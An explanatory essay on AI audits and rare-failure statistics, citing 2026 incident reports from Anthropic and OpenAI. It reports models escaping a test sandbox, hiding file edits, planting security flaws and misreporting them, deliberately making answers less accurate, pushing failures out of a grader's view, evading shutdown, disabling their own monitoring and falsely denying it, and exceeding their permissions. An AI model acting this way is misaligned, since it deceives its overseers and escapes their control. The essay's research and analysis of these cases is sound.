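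People can audit a model's behaviour only in situations they have thought to create. In 2026, Anthropic investigated four incidents in which its models had broken into outside computer systems during cybersecurity tests. Its audits before release had not revealed misalignment this severe. It had never tested the models on a cybersecurity exercise that gave mixed signals about whether it was simulated and had no permitted solution. Having more graders read the transcripts of its existing tests would not have shown how the models would behave in such an exercise.

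The model's own behaviour could be another common cause. OpenAI calls a model reward-seeking if it adjusts its behaviour to what it believes its grader rewards. The company reports that partly trained versions of several leading models reason explicitly about what their graders will reward, without special prompting. A reward-seeking model might do well on every audit whose grader it understood and behave differently elsewhere. In *Training a misaligned reward seeker* (2026), Qi, Wright and colleagues deliberately made a model misaligned and found that ordinary behavioural audits gave little sign of it.

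Other tests of audits have gone better. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) had a person and an automated auditing agent examine five Claude models, three of which they had trained to sabotage Anthropic. The auditors identified all three and flagged neither of the harmless ones. But the three models had not been trained to conceal what they did, so they were easier to catch than the models that worry people most.

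It is also uncertain how far success on planted faults carries over to natural ones. Wen and colleagues tested a detection method that reads a model's internal activity and had been almost perfect at finding planted flaws in programs. It did no better than chance on the misleading answers that their own training had produced. Because that training had faults, the result is weak evidence about current models, but it is a reason to test audits on failures that nobody planted.

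### Keeping audits separate from training

Audits can also lose value because developers train on them. The *Alignment Risk Update* calls this "Goodharting", after Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure becomes less reliable once people aim at it. A model trained directly on an evaluation may learn to do well on it without behaving better in comparable situations. Anthropic adds that developers can cause a similar problem without training on the evaluation, by repeatedly adjusting the training and keeping the changes that raise the score.

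Its answer borrows from how machine learning researchers divide their data. The audits and the monitoring of real use serve as a final test, which nobody trains on or consults while developing a fix. When they reveal a problem, the developer builds a small, unchanging evaluation that recreates it and uses that to compare possible fixes. The training data for the fix come from a third source. For instance, the medicine assistant's developer might discover the swapped doses in real conversations, write a test about two children with nicknames, and train the assistant on keeping two bank customers' accounts apart. If the swaps then became rarer in real conversations, the assistant would have learned something more general than the answers to the test.

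Anthropic followed this approach after early internal use of Mythos Preview revealed worrying behaviour. It added training tasks that penalised the model for misbehaviour such as exceeding its permissions, and deliberately made them different from both its evaluations and the settings where the behaviour had appeared. The tasks rewarded the model only for avoiding the misbehaviour, not for finishing the work. If finishing had also earned a reward, the model might have learned to break the rules less visibly.

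Anthropic also chose not to fix some problems it knew about, including whistleblowing by its models, because it had not studied their causes closely enough. When a problem stays visible, the developer at least knows something is wrong, which a superficial fix might hide.

It is easy to break the separation between a model's written reasoning and its rewards by accident. In about 8% of the reinforcement learning episodes for Mythos Preview, a technical error gave the reward software access to the model's written reasoning. The same error affected two earlier models. Rewarding or penalising that reasoning could teach a model to leave things out of it, so auditors who read it would learn less. Anthropic does not know how much the error changed Mythos Preview's reasoning, but judged the overall risk of Goodharting to be low.

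Anthropic's newer models provide some evidence that training can reduce misbehaviour rather than merely hide it. When Anthropic re-created parts of the 2026 incidents in simulation, Claude Mythos 5, the model behind the most worrying incident, took a severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1. In a separate experiment, extra alignment training reduced biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way lets it continue its task. Anthropic measured this reduction on an evaluation it had kept out of the training.

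When Anthropic asked the newer models about transcripts of the incidents, the models were also more willing to admit that the reasoning was biased. Training that only taught them to hide bias would more likely have made them less willing, although they were judging other models' actions and might be less frank about their own. In the simulations, the newer models took severely harmful actions only after stating that the situation was not real. They were right, so it is hard to know whether they would take such actions on real systems.

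Keeping a fix separate from its test is harder when failures are rare. A developer with ten known cases can use five to design a fix and save five to test it. If there is only one case of swapped doses, the developer has to base both the training material and the test on the same conversation.

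## Which failures still occur in frontier AI systems

For one class of failure, Anthropic has come close to the point where the worst cases are too rare to learn from easily. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, an account of the model's tests and behaviour, describes the model as the best-aligned the company had released, by a significant margin. In the same passage, Anthropic says that the model probably poses the greatest alignment-related risk of any it had released.

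Anthropic explains the apparent contradiction by comparing the model to a mountain guide. An experienced guide is more careful than a novice, but clients hire experienced guides for harder climbs and follow them to more dangerous places, where the added risk can outweigh the guide's extra care.

### How far misbehaviour fell

In Anthropic's tests, attempts to misuse Mythos Preview succeeded less than half as often as with its predecessor, Claude Opus 4.6, and the new model did not refuse more harmless requests. Behaviour related to deception also fell by more than half. In one simulation, Mythos Preview had to finish a difficult task under time pressure, with no human to consult and an easy way to do damage. It took a destructive action 0.3% of the time.

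A few results were worse. In one test, outside testers gave the model transcripts to continue in which it appeared to have already begun undermining AI safety research. An early version continued the sabotage in 12% of cases and a later one in 7%, compared with 3% for Opus 4.6. Neither version started any sabotage unprompted, so Anthropic regards this as a fairly narrow weakness.

Anthropic also took real coding sessions in which a model had done something destructive, cut them off just before the destructive action, and had both models continue. Mythos Preview behaved less destructively, though how much less depended heavily on which model's sessions Anthropic used. Anthropic acknowledges that the method is biased, because a new model that behaved just as badly but in different situations would look safer than it was.

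### The incidents that remained

Anthropic's staff began using an early version widely on February 24, 2026. By April 7, when Anthropic published the system card, it had observed a few dozen significant incidents in internal use. Nearly all of them, including the most severe, involved versions that had not yet received some of Anthropic's most effective training against such behaviour.

In one case, a researcher asked the model to stop one evaluation that was no longer producing useful results. The model stopped all similar evaluations, including those of other staff, despite specific warnings to be careful. In another case, the model was preparing code-related material for a staff member and posted the material on a public web page.

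In the best-known incident, a simulated user in a test told the model to escape from a secured computer and send a message to the researcher running the test. The model succeeded, and the researcher learned of this from an unexpected email. Without being asked, the model then posted details of its method on several obscure but public websites.

On rare occasions, early versions also hid what they had done. One found the exact answer to an estimation problem by a prohibited method, then reasoned that its own answer should not be too accurate. Another found a way to edit files without permission and kept the changes out of the edit history. When asked to look for security flaws in software, early versions occasionally inserted flaws and reported them as if they had already been there, although only in isolated test environments.

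In its monitoring, Anthropic found attempts to get round restrictions in fewer than one in 10,000 completions (single outputs from the model). It found clearly dishonest behaviour, such as the planted security flaws, in fewer than one in 500,000, and no clear case of it in the final version. The absence of clear cases is more reassuring if staff had used the final version a lot.

Anthropic is fairly confident that the model was trying to finish the user's task by unwanted means, not pursuing a hidden goal. If so, incidents that look very different may be the same kind of failure, and training against some of them could prevent others. The models Anthropic released later in 2026 provide a rough test of this.

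### How a lower failure rate can leave the harm unchanged

The comparison with the mountain guide can be written as a formula:

expected harm = failure rate × exposure × severity

Severity here is the average harm from a failure. Human review reduces it, because a failure that someone catches in time does little or no harm.

Suppose a company uses an AI agent that fails once in 10,000 tasks. Staff give it 100,000 tasks a month and check most of its work. A new version fails a tenth as often. Staff come to trust it, so they give it twice as many tasks, check less of its work and let it change more important systems.

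| | Old agent | New agent |
|---|---|---|
| Failure rate | 1 in 10,000 tasks | 1 in 100,000 tasks |
| Tasks per month | 100,000 | 200,000 |
| Failures per month | 10 | 2 |
| Failures that get past review | 20% | 50% |
| Harm from each failure that gets past review | $5,000 | $10,000 |
| Expected harm per month | $10,000 | $10,000 |

The new agent does as much harm each month as the old one, but the company gets twice as much work done. If staff had kept reviewing work and granting access as they did before, the harm would have fallen to $2,000 a month even with twice as many tasks. The developer now has only two failures a month to learn from instead of ten, and each does more damage on average.

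Anthropic judged the overall risk from Mythos Preview to be very low, but higher than for its previous models, for reasons that match the rows of the table. The model is more capable, particularly at breaking into computer systems, so it can do more harm when it misbehaves. It often solves problems in ways that an ordinary user finds hard to follow, so casual review catches less. And because it is reliable, people have good reason to give it more freedom and watch it less closely.

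A better model can have the same overall failure rate as its predecessor if people give it harder work. Suppose the old model fails at one in 10,000 short tasks and one in 100 long tasks, and 1% of its tasks are long. It fails at about one in 5,000 tasks overall. The new model is ten times as reliable at both kinds of task, but 20% of its tasks are long, so it also fails at about one in 5,000.

It is hard to tell how much of the increase in incidents with Mythos Preview came from changes in use. In the model's system card, Anthropic attributes the increase mainly to wider use and, to a lesser extent, to slightly worse behaviour in early versions. Elsewhere in the card, it says the risk from all the versions it used was generally due to their capabilities and new uses, not to any decline in alignment. Separating the effects of use and behaviour would require knowing how much staff used each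 version and for what.

### What a day of testing missed

Anthropic expected Mythos Preview to be unusually capable, so for the first time it held a model back from its internal coding tools for a 24-hour alignment review. Staff from several teams ran about a dozen kinds of test in parallel. They used automated auditors to interview the model, tried to persuade it to steal its own weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), and replayed a week of real requests from Anthropic's coding agents. The staff found no sign of consistent misaligned goals and recommended going ahead.

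The review did find some milder problems, such as the model's tendency to claim it had completed steps it had skipped. But it missed the most concerning behaviour, which emerged only when staff used the model under monitoring. Anthropic later concluded that the review had not put enough pressure on the model in long tasks. Very long sessions are hard for automated auditors to fake, and rare behaviour takes many sessions to find. Only a small group had access to the model, which limited the variety of situations, and the deadline encouraged testers to look for blatant failures.

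A day of ordinary use could have revealed little. If "a few dozen" means 36, staff across the whole company encountered fewer than one significant incident a day in the six weeks before the system card came out. A group that did one twentieth of the company's work would have had roughly a 4% chance of encountering one in 24 hours. Testers who deliberately create difficult situations can find incidents much faster, but only if those situations trigger failures.

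Anthropic still thinks the review was worthwhile and plans to repeat it with future models. The review might well have caught a model that misbehaved often or blatantly, the most dangerous kind to release to the whole staff.

### Whether later models stopped doing it

Claude Opus 4.8, released in May, seemed to do better. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for that model reports that it gave dishonest accounts of its own coding work about a fifth as often as Mythos Preview. It also got around restrictions less often, though it was no better with limits on network access. Its worst incidents were milder, but Anthropic points out that staff had used it less before release. With less use, the worst incident is likely to be milder even if the model is no safer.

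In another unusual case, an AI grader was checking the last 400 kilobytes of Opus 4.8's work and kept telling it to continue because some tests had failed. Opus 4.8 planned to stop writing "failed" and to produce enough clean output to push the earlier failures out of the grader's view. In about 0.1% of training episodes, it speculated about pleasing a grader by doing something other than what the task was meant to achieve. Anthropic calls this speculation the most concerning trend in the model's training, although it did not see a matching increase in bad behaviour.

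Some of the recklessness returned in June with Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for that model and its more restricted version, Claude Fable 5, reports a somewhat higher rate of reckless or destructive actions than for Opus 4.8. Mythos 5 got around restrictions about as often as Mythos Preview had. Mythos 5 once invented a message from a user approving a change to an experiment, then made the change.

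Its strangest failure occurred when Anthropic accidentally started several copies in the same workspace to solve mathematics problems. The copies began shutting down one another's processes, and some disguised their process names or launched decoys to avoid being shut down. Repeated evaluations of a single agent in its own workspace could not have produced this failure.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, published in July, reports no new concerning alignment properties. By September, Anthropic had raised its assessment of catastrophic risk from misalignment from "very low" to "low", according to its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1. The company had become less certain after its models broke into outside systems during cybersecurity tests. Mythos 5.1 tried to reach resources outside its test environment significantly less often than Mythos 5,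 but was slightly worse than Opus 5 on overall misaligned behaviour.

An outside tester also found Fable 5.1 reading files outside its test environment, then discovered that the earlier Fable 5 had used the same weakness. Anthropic rates the incident as low severity, but it shows that a failure first found in a new model may already have occurred in an older one. Anthropic acknowledges that outside evaluators, not its own tests, caught both this and the cybersecurity incidents.

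The reckless behaviour became milder in some models and returned in others, but it never disappeared. Training against it may have helped a great deal, since nobody knows how a model as capable as Mythos 5 would have behaved without that training. But if all these incidents belong to one family, several rounds of fixes have not removed the problem.

The published rates are too coarse to show how much progress there has been. For Mythos Preview, Opus 4.8, Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic reports that attempts to get round restrictions occurred in less than 0.01% of the completions it monitored. The true rate could have fallen 90-fold across these models, from 0.009% to 0.0001%, and the reported figure would be the same. The rate per task can also be much higher than the rate per completion, because a long task can involve hundreds of completions. At a rate of 0.01% per completion, about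 one in 20 tasks with 500 completions would contain at least one attempt, if attempts occurred independently.

In November, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, which are the same model with different safeguards. According to *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), the model wrote a computer-checkable version of the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 30 hours and helped engineers complete software migrations that would otherwise have been infeasible. Long, difficult jobs like these are the hardest to imitate in a test.

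The model's good behaviour in tests may also be weaker evidence than it was for earlier models. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, the LessWrong user cheema (2026) notes that 43% of Mythos 5.2's audit transcripts scored high for evaluation awareness, compared with 35% for Mythos 5.1. Under Anthropic's scoring, a high score means that the model treated the situation as a test and let this influence a real choice. The post criticises the system card for giving little or no estimate of whether this made the model behave better or worse.

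### OpenAI's published incidents

OpenAI has the same problem. In October 2026, *Fortune* reported in "OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents" that OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, most from May or June. Comparing that count with Anthropic's few dozen incidents from one model doesn't show whose agents misbehave less, because each company chooses what counts as an incident and their agents do different amounts of work.

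The most prominent case was a breach of an Australian data portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. According to "Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach" (*Information Age*, 2026), an OpenAI agent broke into the portal in June, but the government did not hear of it until September. The prime minister described the direct effects as minor and the incident as "completely unacceptable". Seeking access without permission was already a familiar failure, since early versions of Mythos Preview had searched for passwords and other credentials that Anthropic had not given them. It was less familiar for the victim to be a government that had no part in testing the agent.

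OpenAI described two more recent cases on October 20, according to the ABC News report "OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring" (2026). In each, an agent treated routine instructions as permission to weaken OpenAI's safety monitoring, and one of the agents then falsely denied doing so. Mythos 5 also read too much into an instruction after a safety filter had blocked its commands, and an early version of Mythos Preview falsely called a blocked action an accident. Weakening the monitoring is new, and it is more worrying because it makes later failures harder to discover. OpenAI said the behaviour might be a "benign" form of excessive persistence, but that it had no satisfying explanation.

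These cases mostly involved familiar kinds of misbehaviour in new settings. That is somewhat encouraging for developers, who can train against overstepping permissions in general without predicting every system an agent might break into. It is less encouraging for testers, who have to find the settings where that training fails.

### Failures that are still common

Many other failures are far from rare. Without additional safeguards, Mythos 5 refused 90.25% of malicious coding requests, so it failed to refuse about one in ten. It refused 85.71% of harmful tasks that involved operating a computer. A few hundred such tests will produce dozens of failures for a developer to learn from. Early users of Mythos 5 also complained that it stopped complex work before finishing, and users of Opus 4.8 complained that it was overconfident and sometimes told them to go to bed.

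How often prompt injection succeeds depends on the attacker. Single attempts from a fixed collection of attacks succeeded 0.1% of the time against Fable 5.1. A stronger automated attacker, which had practised on the 40 coding scenarios used in the test, succeeded in 56.87% of attempts. An extra layer of protection reduced this to 12.80%.

Without that layer, the stronger attacker succeeded only against an older model. When Fable 5.1's safeguards detect a request related to cybersecurity, they pass it to Opus 4.8, which is easier to hijack. None of the attacks worked in the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself, so the safeguards had brought back a failure that the newer model had largely overcome.

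### Why incident counts can rise while failure rates fall

Documented AI incidents rose from 149 in 2023 to 233 in 2024 and 362 in 2025, according to Stanford University's AI Index, which draws on the AI Incident Database. This increase does not necessarily mean that AI is becoming less safe. The records cover much more than the behaviour of the most advanced models, including scams and deepfakes in which the AI did what its user wanted.

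As with the robotaxi recalls, a rising count doesn't necessarily mean a rising rate. Incidents per use fell by about a fifth if people used AI three times as much in 2025 as in 2023, but rose by about a fifth if they used it only twice as much. The databases have no reliable measure of how much people use AI, partly because it is in so many products and because one use might be a short question or a week of unsupervised programming.

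The count also depends on how many incidents people notice and report. Suppose the database recorded 1% of all incidents in 2023 and 2% in 2025, because journalists had become more interested in them. The true number would have risen from 14,900 to 18,100, an increase of 21% instead of the recorded 143%. The count could also understate the increase, if agents now do more of their work where nobody is watching.

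Developers can estimate failure rates better than outsiders can, since they can count how often people use their models and monitor some of that use. But their monitors miss some failures, and developers rarely publish the number of uses alongside the number of incidents. Without both figures, an outsider can't tell whether 19 incidents came from a million agent tasks or a billion.

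## What zero or a few observed failures can prove

Suppose a developer reports 10,000 tests and no failures. The true failure rate could be zero, one in a billion or one in 20,000, since any of these could easily produce that result. A short calculation shows that the result makes only fairly high failure rates implausible.

### The rule of three

If a system fails with probability p per use, and the uses are independent, the chance of no failures in n uses is (1 − p)ⁿ. The usual 95% upper limit is the value of p at which a clean run would have only a 5% chance:

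(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is about −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

By the statistical rule of three, if a system passes n tests without a failure, we can have 95% confidence that its failure rate is below about 3/n. After 10,000 tests without a failure, the limit is three failures in 10,000 uses. If people then use the system a billion times a day, a failure rate at that limit would mean 300,000 failures a day. To bring the limit down to one failure a day, the developer would need three billion tests without a failure.

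The same rule applies to the dishonest behaviour that Anthropic looked for in Claude Mythos Preview. To show with 95% confidence that the final version was below the reported rate of one in 500,000 completions, Anthropic would have needed to monitor 1.5 million of its completions without finding a case.

The 3/n limit means that a higher failure rate would have produced a run with no failures less than 5% of the time. It does not mean that there is a 95% chance of the rate being below 3/n. To calculate that chance, the developer also needs to estimate how likely each rate was before the test.

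The tests also have to be independent and resemble real use. If the 10,000 tests are 100 questions reworded 100 times each, and all the versions of a question pass or fail together, the developer has in effect run 100 tests and the limit is 3%. The rule doesn't hold if the developer keeps running new rounds of tests until one has no failures. A system that fails once in 10,000 uses has a 37% chance of passing a round of 10,000 new tests, but about a 75% chance of passing at least one of three rounds. The rule also doesn't apply when a developer reruns tests after fixing the failures they revealed.

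Developers can sometimes learn about failure rates below 3/n by extrapolating from milder signs of trouble, or by provoking failures and correcting the estimate to account for this. Both methods require assumptions that simple counting does not.

### Limits after one or two failures

If the tests reveal one or two failures, the developer can also calculate a lower limit. The standard exact method, called Clopper-Pearson, sets the upper limit at the failure rate that would give only a 5% chance of seeing that few failures or fewer, and the lower limit at the rate that would give only a 5% chance of seeing that many or more. A Bayesian calculation instead starts with a prior, a statement of how plausible each rate was before the test, and updates it with the results. The table uses a flat prior, which treats all rates as equally plausible, and converts each rate into failures per day at a billion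 uses a day.

| Failures in 10,000 tests | Simple estimate | Exact 90% interval | Bayesian 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 to 300,000 | 5,000 to 300,000 |
| 1 | 100,000 | 5,000 to 470,000 | 36,000 to 470,000 |
| 2 | 200,000 | 36,000 to 630,000 | 82,000 to 630,000 |

After a single failure, the exact upper limit is more than 90 times the lower limit. The two methods agree on the upper limits only because the prior is flat. The Jeffreys prior, another common choice, gives more weight to very low rates and lowers the upper limit after no failures from 3/n to 1.9/n. The choice of prior matters less as failures accumulate.

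The lower limits are valid only if the developer decided before testing which failure to count. Suppose a system has 100,000 failure modes that each occur once in a billion uses. The chance of seeing at least one of them in 10,000 tests is 63%. A developer who then looked up that mode in the table would conclude that it happens at least 5,000 times a day, when it happens about once a day. A surprising failure is therefore poor evidence that this particular failure is common, though it does suggest strongly that the system has surprising failures.

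### How many incidents it takes to confirm a fix

Suppose a failure occurs once in a million uses and a developer makes a change that halves the rate. The developer counts incidents over equal numbers of uses before and after the change, and wants an 80% chance of detecting the improvement using a test with a 5% false positive rate.

If the expected count is λ before the change, it is λ/2 afterwards. Counts of rare, independent events follow a Poisson distribution, and the square root of such a count has a standard deviation of about one half, almost regardless of its average. The difference between two square roots therefore has a standard deviation of about 0.71. The 5% and 80% requirements together mean that the true difference must be 2.49 times as large:

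√λ − √(λ/2) ≈ 2.49 × 0.71 ≈ 1.76

This gives λ ≈ 36. The developer needs about 36 million uses before the change and 36 million after it, or slightly more with an exact test. By comparison, the medicine assistant confused pounds with kilograms once in 100 conversations, so detecting a halving of that rate would take 3,600 conversations on each side.

The swapped doses occur once in ten million conversations, so detecting the change would require 360 million conversations before it and 360 million after. At ten million conversations a day, that is 36 days before and 36 days after, and over that time the assistant would swap the doses of about 54 pairs of children. Old records could supply the first 36 days, but only if someone can still find the failures in them.

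A developer needs about seven expected incidents beforehand to confirm a change that removes a failure completely, but about 280 to confirm one that removes only a fifth of the incidents. Small improvements to rare failures are therefore almost impossible to confirm individually, although a developer could test whether a whole year's changes had reduced the total number of incidents.

Developers can also see improvements that never happened. They tend to start work on a failure after an unusual cluster of complaints. The next month will probably bring fewer complaints even if their change does nothing, so the cluster should not be the baseline for judging the change.

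### When false alarms outnumber real failures

All these calculations assume that the grader is right, but when failures are rare, false alarms can far outnumber them, as in the search for swapped doses. If a system fails once in 100,000 uses, and its grader catches 90% of failures but wrongly flags 0.1% of good outputs, the grader will flag about 1,009 outputs in a million uses, and only nine of them will be real failures.

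A developer who knows the false-alarm rate can subtract the expected false alarms, but has to know the rate very precisely. If it is 0.101% rather than 0.1%, a million uses will produce ten extra false alarms, which is more than the number of real failures the grader caught. Measuring the rate that precisely would take about ten million outputs that the developer already knew to be good.

False alarms make it even harder to confirm a fix. Halving this failure rate reduces the grader's flags from about 1,009 per million uses to about 1,004. Detecting such a small drop takes more than 600 million uses on each side of the comparison, rather than the 3.6 million needed with a perfect grader.

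The remedy is to check the flagged cases again. An expert who reviewed all 1,009 without error would reduce the requirement to four million uses on each side. A second automated grader with the same error rates would leave about eight real failures and one false alarm, but only if its mistakes were independent of the first grader's. Two graders built on similar models may well misjudge the same outputs.

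A clean run proves less if the grader misses some failures. If the grader catches 90% of failures, the upper limit on the failure rate after n clean tests rises only from 3/n to 3.3/n. But if it catches 1%, the limit is 300/n, so 10,000 clean tests are compatible with a system that fails 3% of the time. The developer can't tell from the clean tests how many failures the grader misses. They can check by planting known failures and counting how many the grader catches, though planted failures may be easier to catch than natural ones.

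### What earlier beliefs add

Few developers rely on testing alone, because they also know how they built the system and how similar systems behaved. *Littlewood and Rushby's Approach Through Specialist Architecture* distinguishes the actual probability that a system will fail, which nobody may ever know, from the probability that an assessor can justify from the evidence. Bayes' theorem describes how test results should change the assessor's probability.

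Suppose an assessor thinks there is a 50% chance that a system lacks a certain flaw. If the flaw is present, it shows once in a million uses. After n clean trials, the probability that the flaw is absent is

0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5 × exp(−n/1,000,000))

An assessor who starts out 50% confident that the system lacks the flaw would be only 52.5% confident after a hundred thousand clean trials, because a system with the flaw would pass them all about 90% of the time. Three million clean trials would raise that confidence to 95%. After the same three million trials, an assessor who started at 90% would be at 99.4%, and one who started at 10% would be at 69%. The three assessors still disagree about whether to release the system, despite having seen the same evidence.

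Littlewood and Strigini calculated that, for an assessor with no useful prior knowledge, a system that has run for t hours without failing has a 50% chance of running for at least another t hours. If this assessor wants even odds of a billion hours without failure, they must first watch the system run for a billion hours without failure. Strong prior knowledge allows a much shorter test, but the test then adds much less to the assessor's confidence. In one of their examples, an assessor who wants even odds of a million failure-free hours but can test for only a thousand essentially has to believe the claim before the test begins.

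A development method's good record with earlier products is weaker evidence that the next one will succeed than one might hope. If the method has succeeded n times out of n, and the assessor knew nothing about it beforehand, the probability of success next time is (n + 1)/(n + 2). After ten successes, the next product still has a 1 in 12 chance of falling short. Littlewood and Strigini think even this estimate is probably optimistic, because a new product is rarely similar enough to the old ones. They also found that a good development record and a long test without failures together give more confidence than either alone, but not dramatically more.

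### Conservative Bayesian inference and its critics

An assessor can easily get a reassuring answer by choosing a convenient prior. Conservative Bayesian inference makes this harder because the assessor states only as much prior belief as the evidence supports, and the calculation uses the worst case for everything left unstated.

For example, an assessor might be 50% confident, from the way a system was built, that a failure happens no more than once in ten million uses. The assessor wants to show that it happens no more than once in a million. The least favourable belief consistent with that 50% confidence puts a 50% chance on a rate of exactly one in ten million and 50% on a rate just above one in a million. A system that just misses the target is the hardest bad system to detect, because it is more likely than any worse system to get through testing without a failure.

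From this starting point, the assessor needs about 3.3 million clean uses to become 95% confident. An assessor who starts at 90% confidence needs 0.8 million, and one who starts at 10% needs 5.7 million. These figures hold for any detailed prior that fits the assessor's statement, so a critic can dispute the statement without having to argue about the prior's exact shape.

In an email that Chambers quotes in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (2025), Strigini says he and his colleagues did this work to find out how much a period of safe driving could add to the claims a developer could already make. He considers this more realistic than considering only mileage, since nobody would build a vehicle without taking many precautions. But he adds that strong claims remain hard to prove, and that confidence after safe operation still depends heavily on confidence before it.

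One weakness is that nobody may hold the pessimistic belief the method assumes. In a version that puts an upper bound on the expected failure rate, an assessor starts 50% confident that a flaw is absent. The worst case after a million clean uses is a flaw that appears about once in 780,000 uses, and after ten million, about once in 7.8 million. But what someone believed before a test cannot depend on how long the test ran, so the result is a safe upper bound rather than anyone's considered opinion. The assessor must also choose the initial 50%, and may have little basis for preferring it to 20% or 80%.

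Other engineers object to any argument from past operation. In the same exchange, Derek Jones says he has many problems with Poisson models of software failure. Les Chambers goes further, arguing that each changed line of code, or each changed parameter in a neural network, invalidates claims based on safe operating hours. He cites a 2019 outage at the internet company Cloudflare, when one bad firewall rule took down a large part of the internet.

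Old evidence keeps some value after an update, although Chambers is right that a small change can do unlimited damage. Suppose a developer is practically certain that a system has no flaw that causes a failure once in a million uses, and one update in 100 introduces such a flaw. After the next update, the developer should still be 99% confident that the system has none. Reaching 99.9% takes another 2.3 million uses without a failure, and a developer who updates the system every week may never have time to collect them. Strigini says he and his colleagues have extended the method to cover changes to a car or to its use.

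### Why testing cannot establish extreme reliability

Engineers faced these limits long before language models existed. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, recall that they wrote their 1993 paper in response to requirements that safety-critical software fail less than once in a billion hours. Even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years would have about a 10% chance of one such failure, and the software is only one of many systems that could bring down an aircraft.

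Also in 1993, Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, calculated how long it would take to test such a claim. The system in their example has one chance in a billion of failing during a ten-hour mission, or about one failure in ten billion hours. A tester running one copy would wait 1.14 million years, on average, to see it fail. With 10,000 copies the wait would be 114 years, and a single failure would still give only a very rough estimate. They say test budgets for these systems rarely cover more than ten copies.

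They also considered whether developers could test for a shorter time and extrapolate from the fall in the failure rate as bugs were removed. In one experimental program, the chance of failure per input fell from 98% after the first bug was removed to less than 0.1% after the sixth. If that trend continued, the program would meet the requirement after 23 bugs were removed, but finding the 23rd would take 340,000 years. Across the six programs in the experiment, finding the last bug would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years. These estimates assume that the trend continues far beyond the data.

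Butler and Finelli allow one exception, for systems that receive inputs slowly but can be tested quickly. If a system handles one input a day and a test takes a tenth of a second, the 1.14 million years shrink to about 16 months. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, likewise argues that reliability can be quantified in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in all. Ashmore, who worked at a British defence laboratory, worries that standards will omit such measurements because they are not always practical, and that developers who merely follow a standard will miss chances to reduce risk.

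A chat assistant is closer to the exception than to an aircraft, because its developer can run thousands of copies and simulate conversations much faster than people hold them. A few million test conversations are therefore feasible. However, Butler and Finelli point out that a tester must also decide whether each answer is correct, which often takes longer than producing it. For language models, grading capacity is likely to limit testing before computing power does, and simulated conversations may leave out whatever triggers the failure.

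### How far self-driving cars would have to drive

Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, a research institute, applied the same reasoning to self-driving cars in *Driving to Safety* (2016). According to the abstract, which the security expert Bruce Schneier quotes in *AI vs. Human Drivers* (2025), showing how reliably the cars avoid deaths and injuries would take at least hundreds of millions of miles of driving, and in some cases hundreds of billions. They concluded that developers cannot simply "drive their way to safety" before release, and that regulation should adapt as evidence comes in.

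The rule of three gives the lower end of that range. People in the United States drive about 3.2 trillion miles a year and about 40,000 die on the roads, which is about one death per 80 million miles. A fleet would have to drive three times as far, 240 million miles, without a death to show with 95% confidence that it was no deadlier than average. Estimating its death rate to within about 20% would take roughly 100 deaths, and so billions of miles.

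Kalra and Paddock give one figure of 8.8 billion miles, which 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would take about 400 years to cover. Jones calls this calculation "silly" and asks why anyone would assume only 100 cars. At the same speed, 100,000 cars, each driven for an hour a day on 250 days a year, would take 14 years. Strigini replies that Kalra and Paddock asked whether a developer could prove a car safe before its mass use, and that a large fleet can supply the evidence only after the public has accepted the risk. He compares this with certifying an airliner, where good statistics for most earlier types cannot show whether the new type is one of the rare dangerous ones.

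### What Waymo's mileage settles

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's robotaxis had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver, passing the 240-million-mile mark. Waymo compares their record with that of human drivers in the same areas, adjusted for where its cars drive most. It reports 55 fewer crashes that caused a serious injury or death, a 95% reduction. Those figures imply that its cars had three such crashes, when human drivers would have had about 58.

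A count as small as three is enough here to show a reduction from the human figure. The exact 95% interval runs from 0.6 to 8.8, and even 8.8 would be 85% below the human figure. More common outcomes provide evidence much sooner. Waymo reached statistical significance in Atlanta after 5.4 million miles, with 94% fewer crashes that set off an airbag and 86% fewer that injured anyone.

Outside researchers have reached a similar conclusion about ordinary crashes, though with a smaller effect. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) studied about 50 million driverless miles up to the end of 2024. They did the study for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research group funded by insurers. Waymo's rate of crashes that people would normally report to the police was 68% below the human rate. The estimate is based on only 64 crashes. The researchers also had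 to judge which crashes a reasonable person would have reported, because Waymo had to report even trivial contact, while human drivers leave about half of all crashes unreported. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) gives a rate 35% below the human one in San Francisco and 4% above it in Austin, where the sample was small.

Teoh and colleagues found no reports of fatal crashes involving any company's driverless cars over the period. For Waymo's 50 million miles, the rule of three gives an upper limit on the death rate of one per 17 million miles, almost five times the national average. The record could therefore have come from cars that never kill anyone or are much deadlier than human drivers.

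The larger mileage of 2026 narrows the range but does not establish whether Waymo's death rate is below the human average. At the national rate, 271.3 million miles would produce about 3.4 deaths, with about a 3% chance of none and a 15% chance of no more than one, so a single death would make the result inconclusive. These figures are rough because national statistics include rural roads and freeways, which Waymo's comparison leaves out. Waymo says it has not driven far enough for a statistically significant result on deaths and does not report them separately. Any deaths are included in the count of three serious crashes. Waymo's record on deaths would look much like the human average if all three were fatal and considerably better if none were.

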